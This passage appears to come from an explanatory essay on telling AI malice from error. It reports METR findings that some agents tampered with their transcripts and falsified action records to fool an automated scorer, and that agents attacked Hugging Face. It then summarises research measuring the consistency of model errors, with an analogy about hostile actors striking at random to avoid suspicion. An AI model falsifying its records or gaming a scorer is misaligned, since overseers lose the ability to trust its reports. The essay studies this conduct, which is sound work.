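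The records can also be unreliable. At least 20% of the OpenAI agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but more sophisticated ones would have been harder to detect. The agents didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, and whenever they gave a reason for tampering, they said it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable.

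METR's investigators could not run the main model involved, so they could not change the situation and see what it did. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation requires running all the models involved and reproducing their behaviour in similar situations. With that access, investigators could apply Ward and colleagues' test by guaranteeing the agents a passing score and seeing whether they still attacked.

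### Systematic and random errors

If A can't find out why B errs, A can at least measure how consistently B does so. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, do this for AI models by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

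The researchers tested four models or model families from 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This could be partly because harder questions take longer. But the pattern also held across longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

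Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In one model family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. Making these models larger reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent often can't undo an action in the real world and try again.

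Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI systems on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tests with known correct answers, so this is a large extrapolation. Incoherence is also only a share of the error, so it can rise while a model becomes safer or fall while it becomes more dangerous.

Another limit the researchers acknowledge is that bias includes errors from training a model towards the wrong objective. They think this hardly affected their tasks, but worry that such errors could dominate where the training objective is badly specified, since better models would pursue that objective more reliably.

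To apply the measure to the field, we can score a drive through the crop as 1 and a trip round it, the correct choice, as 0. If B drives through with probability p, the error is p, the bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is 1 − p.

| Neighbour | Drives through | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, random slips | 12% | 88% |
| Benign, blind spot | 95% | 5% |
| Hostile | 95% | 5% |
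| Hostile, strikes on random days to avoid suspicion | 10% | 90% |

Since the blind spot produces the same figure as malice, a systematic error doesn't prove a goal. Random-looking errors don't rule one out either. The result also depends on what the observer counts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried many ways to deceive the scorer, so an observer would find a lot of variance in their methods but very little in their aims.
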